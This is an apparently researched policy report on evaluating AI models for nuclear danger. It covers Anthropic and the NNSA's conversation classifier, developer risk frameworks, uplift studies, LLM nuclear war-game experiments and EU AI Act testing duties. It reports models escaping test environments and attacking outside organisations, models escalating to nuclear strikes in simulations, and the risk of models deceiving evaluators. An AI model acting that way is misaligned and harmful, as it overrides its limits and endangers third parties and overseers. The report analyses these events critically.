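Anthropic did not say what share of the prompts were concerning, but it can be roughly estimated from those figures, assuming they all describe the same test. The classifier never flagged a harmless prompt, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning (3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73). In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

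The perfect record on harmless prompts therefore probably comes from around 80 examples, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. The test's mix of harmful and harmless prompts is also nearly the reverse of real use. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, and most people who have them are presumably students, engineers or readers of the news.

The classifier's 94.8% detection rate is best read as the share of fairly obvious cases it catches. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that real conversations often fall somewhere in between. A person seeking help with a weapon has reason to keep the request ambiguous, by splitting it up or presenting it as coursework. The test was closer to a benchmark than to a red-team exercise, although red-teaming had supplied the ideas for it.

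It is also unclear whether Anthropic measured the final figures on new prompts. If it had already used the same prompts to adjust the classifier, the figures will somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

### Rare conversations and false alarms

Even a very good classifier will raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. The numbers below are illustrative because Anthropic has not published rates for real traffic.

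Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot, and 10 of them are concerning. If the classifier catches all 10, a generous assumption, and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, it flags about 1,000 harmless conversations. The company's staff then have about 1,010 flagged conversations to look at, and about 99% of them are false alarms.

The result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

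| False-alarm rate (illustrative) | Harmless conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 10 | about 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 10 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 10 | about 50% |

A test with 80 harmless prompts cannot distinguish between any two rows of this table. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of these conversations correctly and still miss all 10 that mattered.

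The classifier is still useful, because it has cut a million conversations to about a thousand without losing any of the 10, and a second check can sort through a thousand. But if a company suspended every flagged account without that second check, it would punish about a hundred innocent people for each one it had reason to worry about.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on which conversations it covers. A nuclear classifier is more likely to wrongly flag an essay on the Cuban missile crisis than a cake recipe. If only 1,000 of the million conversations concerned nuclear matters, and the 0.1% rate applied only to those, there would be about one false alarm in total. A company that publishes a false-alarm rate should therefore also explain which conversations it counted.

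### Early use on real conversations

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier analyzes only the conversation, so it can miss a spy who asks the same questions as a scientist. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) overstated its ability by describing it as a tool that could tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

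During a period of tension in the Middle East, when nuclear weapons were in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic has another tool that reviews several flagged conversations together and summarises them. With that extra context, the tool correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

Anthropic also reported successes and gave one example. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's own red-teamers had entered during routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the prompts were not written with the classifier in mind, but it also means that the red-teamers were not trying to get past it.

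Anthropic concluded that the classifier had performed well, but it did not publish how many conversations the classifier screened, how many it flagged or how many flags were wrong. Misses are harder to count, even for Anthropic, because someone would have to review conversations that the classifier had passed as harmless.

In a shorter announcement, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could do this easily. The company did not name any that had.

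### How much the tests and the classifier can show

The classifier monitors conversations on Anthropic's own service, so it cannot protect against anyone who has a copy of the model elsewhere. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites experts who believed that determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models, the numbers that make up a trained model. States are also the most likely to have the materials and equipment needed for a nuclear weapon. For open-weight models, no company can monitor how people use every copy.

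The same paper raises a doubt about testing in general. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state with specialists and money, and they cannot easily find out how capable such a state is because that information is classified. This is a strong objection to a company testing alone, but if anything it supports involving the NNSA, which employs nuclear specialists and whose testing facilities were supposed to handle classified information about threats.

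A simpler doubt, which deserves more weight, is that Claude 3 Sonnet may have learned little of use about weapon design. If so, the testers could have asked poor questions and still come away reassured. Whether today's models give meaningful help with nuclear weapons is a separate question.

Anthropic argues that as models become more capable, developers need to keep monitoring whether the models can supply dangerous technical knowledge, and that companies can take useful steps now. This is a good reason to build the classifier early, but it is not evidence that the classifier would stop a capable adversary.

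### What became of the programme

The partnership ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to nuclear testing. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after talks broke down, Trump ordered most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The spokesperson did not say whether testing a model for danger counts as using it.

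The NNSA still wanted to do this work. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget request from April 2026, it sought money for experts who could carry out "timely evaluations" of what frontier models know and can do in nuclear and radiological matters. The wording closely follows Biden's memorandum. The agency requested $200.1 million, up from $148.0 million in 2026, for Nuclear Threat Science, the subprogramme that leads its work on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The total does not show how much is for testing AI, because the subprogramme also studies improvised nuclear devices, foreign weapons and new reactors.

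There is less evidence about other developers. The budget request's plans for Nuclear Threat Science mention open-source and proprietary AI but no specific company. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Those agreements are with CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, so they do not show that the NNSA has red-teamed the three companies' models.

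Biden's instruction to the NNSA is no longer in force. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated June 5, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum, known as NSM-25, and its associated guidance. The White House complained in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the old memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns nuclear testing, so the instruction seems to have been rescinded only because it was part of the memorandum.

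The public text of the new memorandum does not direct the NNSA to test models for nuclear risk. It mentions red-team exercises once, stating that agencies including the Energy Department may conduct them with willing companies to help secure American AI technology, for instance against rivals who try to copy it. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, due by early September 2026, which could direct the NNSA to do nuclear testing of models. The memorandum leaves agencies' legal powers intact, so the NNSA can still test models when a company agrees, but no publicly known presidential instruction now requires it to.

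### What the public cannot check

Much of the secrecy is justified, since nobody should publish the NNSA's best questions or the answers that worried its staff. But outsiders cannot check whether the department met its 2025 deadlines, whether the president received the first yearly assessment, or which models the agency has tested since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The paper is about AI in general, but its argument also applies well to nuclear testing.

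Publishing some of the missing information would reveal little that is sensitive. Anthropic could publish how many harmless prompts it used, whether it kept some back for the final test, and how many flags on real traffic were wrong. The NNSA could name the models it has tested and give the dates.

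## What is known about AI and nuclear danger

To test an AI model for nuclear danger, someone first has to decide how the model could contribute to a disaster. There are four main routes:

- a person learns from the model how to make a weapon;
- the model helps a person or government to obtain nuclear material, or to get around the export controls and border checks on it;
- someone uses the model to attack the computers of a nuclear facility, or the model attacks them unprompted;
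- a government relies on the model's advice in a military crisis, or lets it act.

A test for one of these dangers reveals little about the others. A weapons physicist with a clearance can judge an answer about bomb design but has no special insight into smuggling or how a model would advise a president. The NNSA's publicly known work with Anthropic, including the classifier, mainly concerns what a model tells its users. The ATOMIC Act's list of nuclear incidents is wider, ranging from harmful outputs to loss of control.

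### The Nth Country Experiment

Long before AI became a concern, the US government studied how far a bomb designer could get using public information. In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible nuclear weapon design from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the following year. Livermore called it the Nth Country Experiment because analysts worried that an unknown number, N, of further countries would get the bomb.

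The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records. The physicists could use Livermore's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. A committee oversaw them and communicated with them only in writing. Its members worried that a weapons designer's look of surprise might reveal to the physicists that they were on the right track.

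The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. By the end of 1966 Dobson and Selden had a final design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. Nobody built the bomb, which would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. According to Dobson, the Livermore weapons designer James Frank later told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

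The summary report drew a lot of attention when it became public in 2003. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* that this was because an official study had concluded, more than 30 years earlier, that weapon design had essentially no secrets left.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because its physicists had ability and surroundings that an ordinary graduate with a library card would lack. They were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and when someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, with its computers and its library of unclassified reports.

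The three years also do not show how long a real programme would need for the same step. The physicists chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore critics pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

Above all, Dobson and Selden did not have to make anything. They could assume that their imaginary country had the plutonium, the factories and the trained workers.

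The declassified records show that the physicists' work was Restricted Data from the moment they wrote it down. The Energy Department still withholds their bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. Officials evidently think that a good selection of public sources is worth protecting in itself. Selecting and combining published material is one of the things language models do best, so a developer cannot dismiss the risk just because its model was not trained on classified information.

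### Why material may matter more than information

A common argument holds that AI models add little to nuclear danger because the main obstacle to building a weapon has always been getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not information. Producing either material takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and governments guard existing stocks.

The Nth Country report contains some of the best evidence for this. Two or three physicists could do the design, but an appendix on costs identified plutonium production as the imaginary country's major expense. The reactor and processing plants would typically cost about $60 million to build, in the money of the time, and about $10 million a year to run, including wages for several hundred people. The National Security Archive concludes that access to such material is still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

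OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-4 in 2023 and still does. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, lists fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers to a nuclear weapon. It also says that the necessary information and expertise are considerable and classified.

The counterargument is that AI could help with much more than weapon design. It might help a buyer find suppliers and prepare the paperwork for an order that export officials ought to stop. It might also speed up ordinary engineering. A programme with several hundred staff has to solve thousands of routine problems with pumps, software, schedules and repairs, and a model that saved a few hours on each could shorten the programme without revealing any nuclear secrets. A test limited to weapon design would miss these uses.

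Tacit skill, the practical know-how that people learn by working alongside others who already have it, also matters. Frank told audiences in the 1960s that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on real understanding was much harder. This normally counts in favour of the material argument, because it means that reading is not enough.

But a model, unlike a book, can respond to a user's work. Livermore's managers kept the committee's exchanges with the physicists in writing because an expert's reactions can reveal so much. A model that comments on successive drafts offers a version of the feedback that Livermore withheld, though it is hard to say how good that version is. Much tacit skill was never written down, so a model trained on text may lack it, and a novice cannot easily tell good feedback from confident nonsense.

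The strength of the material argument depends on who wants the weapon. It is strong for an amateur, who will not get the material regardless of a model's output. It is weaker for a state that already has suitable reactors or enrichment plants, but such a state probably has its own specialists and the least need for a chatbot. AI might matter most for a state with money and little expertise, or for a group that had already obtained material. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

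### A controlled study of planning

If material is the main obstacle, a good test should examine whether a model helps people obtain it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study that partly does this. The study, by a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

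Participants took the part of an attacker, with a life history and a motive, and wrote a plan for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- one group planned with an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised the plan with an AI model on the second;
- another had only the search engine;
- a third had the model from the start.

This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Technical experts judged whether each step was accurate, complete and likely to work, and other experts judged how likely security forces were to stop the plot.

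In the nuclear scenario, participants had to plan how to acquire material, transport it and smuggle it across an international border. They did not have to plan the production or assembly of a weapon, so the study does not cover nuclear weapon design.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed a "material" benefit from the model, meaning one that was statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons. This roughly fits the argument about physical material, since hospitals and industry use radioactive sources widely, while hardly anyone outside governments holds the ingredients of a nuclear bomb.

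The results for the two kinds of weapon are hard to compare, though, because participants were selected differently. People in the radiological part needed at least one college-level course covering radiation, while the nuclear part had no minimum and excluded anyone who had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. Better-prepared participants may have made better use of the model.

The study has other limits that matter for nuclear policy. It tested novices, so it cannot show how much a model would help a state's procurement office. The plans were never carried out, so an expert's estimate that a smuggler would probably get through is untested. The researchers also ran the study before the model's release and used it to decide on safeguards, so the results do not describe a product that customers can use.

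### What the developers track and publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set their capability thresholds either for chemical and biological weapons or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, rather than for nuclear weapons alone. OpenAI used to give nuclear risk more separate attention. In 2024, it recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists to test an unreleased version of its o1 model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for relevant experience in industry and government.

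At that time OpenAI rated all four weapon types as one group. In April 2025 its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split them. "Biological and Chemical" became one of three tracked categories, areas where a model's rating determines the safeguards it needs. Nuclear and radiological risk moved to a separate list of subjects for further research.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. It gives no nuclear rating because nuclear risk is not one of the company's tracked categories. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported tests against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, whose named subjects were biology, violence and cybersecurity but not nuclear risk.

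The *Frontier Governance Framework* groups the four weapon types together again, but the wording of its three levels still emphasises biology. A model reaches the middle level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating "known biological or chemical threats", so a model that helped novices only with nuclear weapons would not fit that description. The highest level concerns novel threats, and the examples are biological.

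OpenAI gives two reasons for this. It puts biological tests first because it considers the potential harm greater, and it believes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Both reasons are defensible, but a company that admits it cannot fully measure a risk can still decide in advance what result would stop a release. OpenAI instead promises to keep researching the threat and to consult national security officials on how to assess it.

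Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The April version added a lower level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

Google's threshold covers only actors with modest resources. That restriction makes sense for biology, where the fear is a small group with a laboratory, but it is a poor fit for nuclear weapons because the actors most able to use help with them have the resources of a state.

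Google seems to test its AI models on nuclear subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' practices, records evaluations of biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological capabilities against a threshold that is recognisably Google's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the four together in one chapter, which includes a section on independent external testing. For jailbreaks, the report has separate headings for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, but none for nuclear harm.

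Anthropic's arrangement is different because the NNSA did the nuclear testing and the results are unpublished. The company's public weapons thresholds in 2026 concern chemistry and biology. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's next question is whether a model can replace expert researchers in those fields or greatly speed up their work.

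Biological risks have also driven the companies' most visible precautions. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) cites a 2026 safety report on developers that recently restricted their systems because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

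When a company reports in a system card that a model stayed below its threshold for all four kinds of weapon, most of the evidence may be about biology. Readers often can't tell how many questions were about nuclear weapons or who judged the answers.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear facilities

A cyberattack can do physical damage at a nuclear site. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, but they did not need AI.

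The worry is that AI lets more people carry out attacks of this quality. There is strong evidence of AI's general hacking ability. Herzog and colleagues recount that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says the model can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

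A model might also attack a system that nobody told it to attack. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

These findings are about software in general, and a nuclear plant is an unusual target. Operators typically keep the most important safety equipment off the internet, and some of it is so old that it doesn't use software. An attacker who got in would still have to know what to change, and mechanical safety devices might limit the damage. But plants replace equipment slowly, so known flaws can go unfixed for years. The office computers of a nuclear company also hold plans, staff records and delivery schedules that a thief might want.

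A useful test would therefore have a model attack a realistic copy of a plant's control system, and have nuclear engineers judge how serious each success was. A score on a general hacking benchmark can't replace that. But until someone has run such a test, it would be reckless to treat a model with OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating as harmless to nuclear sites.

### Language models in simulated crises

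Military and intelligence agencies are exploring AI for analysis and planning, so researchers have started to study how language models behave when a crisis could turn nuclear. In an early and much-discussed study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models play all eight imaginary countries in a simulation, and recorded what the countries did to one another.

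Several of the models tended to escalate. The most alarming results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In different runs it ordered a full nuclear attack and gave reasons such as "I just want to have peace in the world." Few organisations would have used that version as an adviser, so its answers are better evidence of the later training's effects than of how a finished product would behave.

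In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more elaborate game with newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. One country had better technology, while its rival had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. Every pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

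On each turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Both sides then publicly stated their intentions and privately chose an action at the same time, and the two did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models were given descriptions of these actions in words, without numbers to show which was more extreme. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew.

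All the games involved nuclear threats or displays by at least one side, and many went further:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

(Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield. Strategic strikes are aimed at the enemy's homeland.)

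The percentages are less precise than they look because each model seems to have made only 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. That makes GPT-5.2's 14% two cases and Gemini's 7% one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the game's accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

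Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. Payne found that when the models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without giving anything up.

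Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. When no time limit was stated, it was restrained, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and never beat another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it used these weapons in every game and won 75% of those against other models. Twice, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

### How much a game can show

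These percentages do not measure the chance that a deployed model would recommend a nuclear strike. The models were role-playing in a story with an invented country and, for one side, a leader whom the instructions described as risk-tolerant. The game also had to have a winner. The results can't show whether a model that never conceded was treating nuclear war as acceptable or avoiding surrender because players who surrender lose.

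Small changes to a game can also greatly change the outcome. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) took the war game from an earlier study, added two simple interventions that required no technical changes to the models, and substantially reduced escalation. A ministry using a model for real decisions would write its own instructions, connect the model to its own information and have officials consider its advice before any decision. The model could behave better or worse there than in Payne's game.

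The models' behavior is also hard to judge without a human comparison, because human players do reckless things in war games too. An earlier study that Payne cites compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. That comparison is more informative than a count of simulated nuclear strikes, though it also came from a game. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

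The games are more useful for revealing flaws in how models are tested than for predicting how a war would go. A tester who ran GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have badly misjudged how it acted as a deadline approached. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Anyone evaluating a model for military advice should vary the time pressure, the stakes and the instructions before describing how the model tends to behave.

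### Where the public evidence lies

Of the four routes, military crises have been studied in the most public detail, and other researchers can repeat the games and read the transcripts. The results are weak evidence about real systems. There is strong evidence that the best models are dangerous at hacking in general, but the developers' headline findings do not show what the models could do at a nuclear facility. There is very little evidence about whether AI can help people acquire and move material, beyond one study of novices' written plans.

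Knowledge of weapon design has had the most expert attention, from the NNSA and from OpenAI's specialists, but almost no results are public. The Nth Country Experiment shows that very able people in the 1960s could make substantial progress on a weapon design using published sources, but it can't show how much a language model would help someone less able today.

The amount of published evidence on each danger depends largely on how easy that evidence is to publish. Anyone with a commercial account can have two chatbots threaten each other with nuclear war and post the results online, but a team that found a model giving correct answers about weapon design would have good reason, and perhaps a legal duty, not to publish the finding.

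## Legal duties to test in the European Union and US states, 2024 to 2026

Testing of AI models for nuclear risk in the United States has so far depended on companies' consent. In the European Union, developers of the largest models have been legally required to do adversarial testing since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed bills covering similar models, but these mostly require developers to publish a description of their precautions and let them choose the tests.

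### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Roughly, a risk is systemic if it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could harm health, safety, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Biden's 2023 order also used a computing threshold, which was ten times higher.

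A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Article 2, as it appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, so the number of covered models is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as of May 2026. The experts who led drafting of the EU's detailed guidance had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds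 of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The evaluation must follow standardised methods that reflect the state of the art and must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

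The Act does not define "adversarial testing", but Annex XI, which lists the required documentation, gives red-teaming as an example. The word "adversarial" implies that somebody is trying to make the model fail, which Biden's order had left optional. However, the Act sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attacks, and Article 55 does not mention nuclear weapons. A company that hired five people for an afternoon could argue that it had done adversarial testing, though it would have more trouble showing that the testing reflected the state of the art.

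*Annex XI*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the developer to describe its evaluation strategy in detail, including the results, the criteria and measures it used, and how it looked for limitations. The developer must also describe any internal or external adversarial testing "where applicable", an odd qualification because Article 55 makes such testing compulsory for every model in this class. These descriptions are for regulators, who must keep them confidential, so the public may never see them.

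The Act does not require developers to hire outside testers. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows either internal or independent external testing and calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market.

### How the Code of Practice turns the duty into steps

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to give developers a way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, for one, declined. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the Act.

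Signatories first draw up their own list of risks to assess, but some are compulsory. These include "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents", loss of control and cyberattacks, according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The Code's description of the weapons risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and help with acquiring materials as well as with designing weapons. Testing only for knowledge of bomb design therefore leaves out part of the risk. Signatories then write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

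The Code's examples of tests include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and "proxy evaluations for classified materials". In a proxy evaluation, testers who cannot use secret questions substitute unclassified ones that call for similar skills. This lets a company without cleared staff do some testing for nuclear risk. But only someone who knows the secret material can check whether the substitutes are good, so a company working alone could learn very little from passing a proxy test.

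The company must also try to bring out the model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this part of the Code as requiring testers to use state-of-the-art methods, guard against a model that deceives them during the test, and match what a real wrongdoer could do. They might give the model more time to reason, connect it to tools or train it further. Matching a wrongdoer is demanding for nuclear risk, because the people best placed to use the model's help may work for a state.

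Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless their model is similarly safe to one already shown to be safe, or they have made reasonable efforts and cannot find any. The evaluators should get adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). CSIS reports that industry objected to this requirement because the Act does not contain it, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could matter a good deal in nuclear testing, because few qualified people exist and most work for governments.

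The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin because tests might have missed something and somebody might defeat the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

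This is stricter than anything in Biden's order. But the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one risk, so a company can apparently comply by using tiers written mainly about biology, as OpenAI's are.

### What the company reports

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk at full ability, to show how much depends on the safeguards. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Requiring random samples is sensible because a company choosing its own might pick flattering ones.

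The company attaches any available reports from outside testers, subject to confidentiality, or explains which exception applied if no outsiders tested the model. It normally updates its own report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

The company may not black out any of the report unless national security law requires it. That exception probably matters most for nuclear testing. If the NNSA tests an American company's model in a classified setting, US law will presumably keep the important findings from the AI Office. European officials could then receive a thorough account of the model's biological risks but very little about its nuclear risks.

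### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on August 10, 2026, sets out the procedure. The European Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including access equal to or greater than what the company gives its own staff. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests, after considering any ties they have to the developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model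 off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which would help protect sensitive questions. Unlike the NNSA, the Commission does not need the company's consent. It still needs people who can judge the answers, and for weapon design those people must know a nuclear-armed state's secrets. France is the only nuclear-armed state in the EU.

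Staff are scarce. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported. The Code's chairs had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### The dispute over research and testing

The first use of these powers concerns harm caused during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies.

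The two had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One point was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

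*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, the Act does not cover a laboratory accident with an unreleased model, and some lawyers argued in October that both incidents fall under these exclusions.

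But the Act also calls for developers to evaluate their models before release, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. Neither makes much sense if the law doesn't cover anything that happens before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

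The two sets of provisions can be reconciled if the duties begin when a company releases a model. The company must then show that it had tested the model earlier, but the Commission cannot fine it merely for running a test badly. This is probably the most natural reading of the text, but it has the awkward result that a company that judged a model too dangerous to release could keep running it internally without any duties under Article 55.

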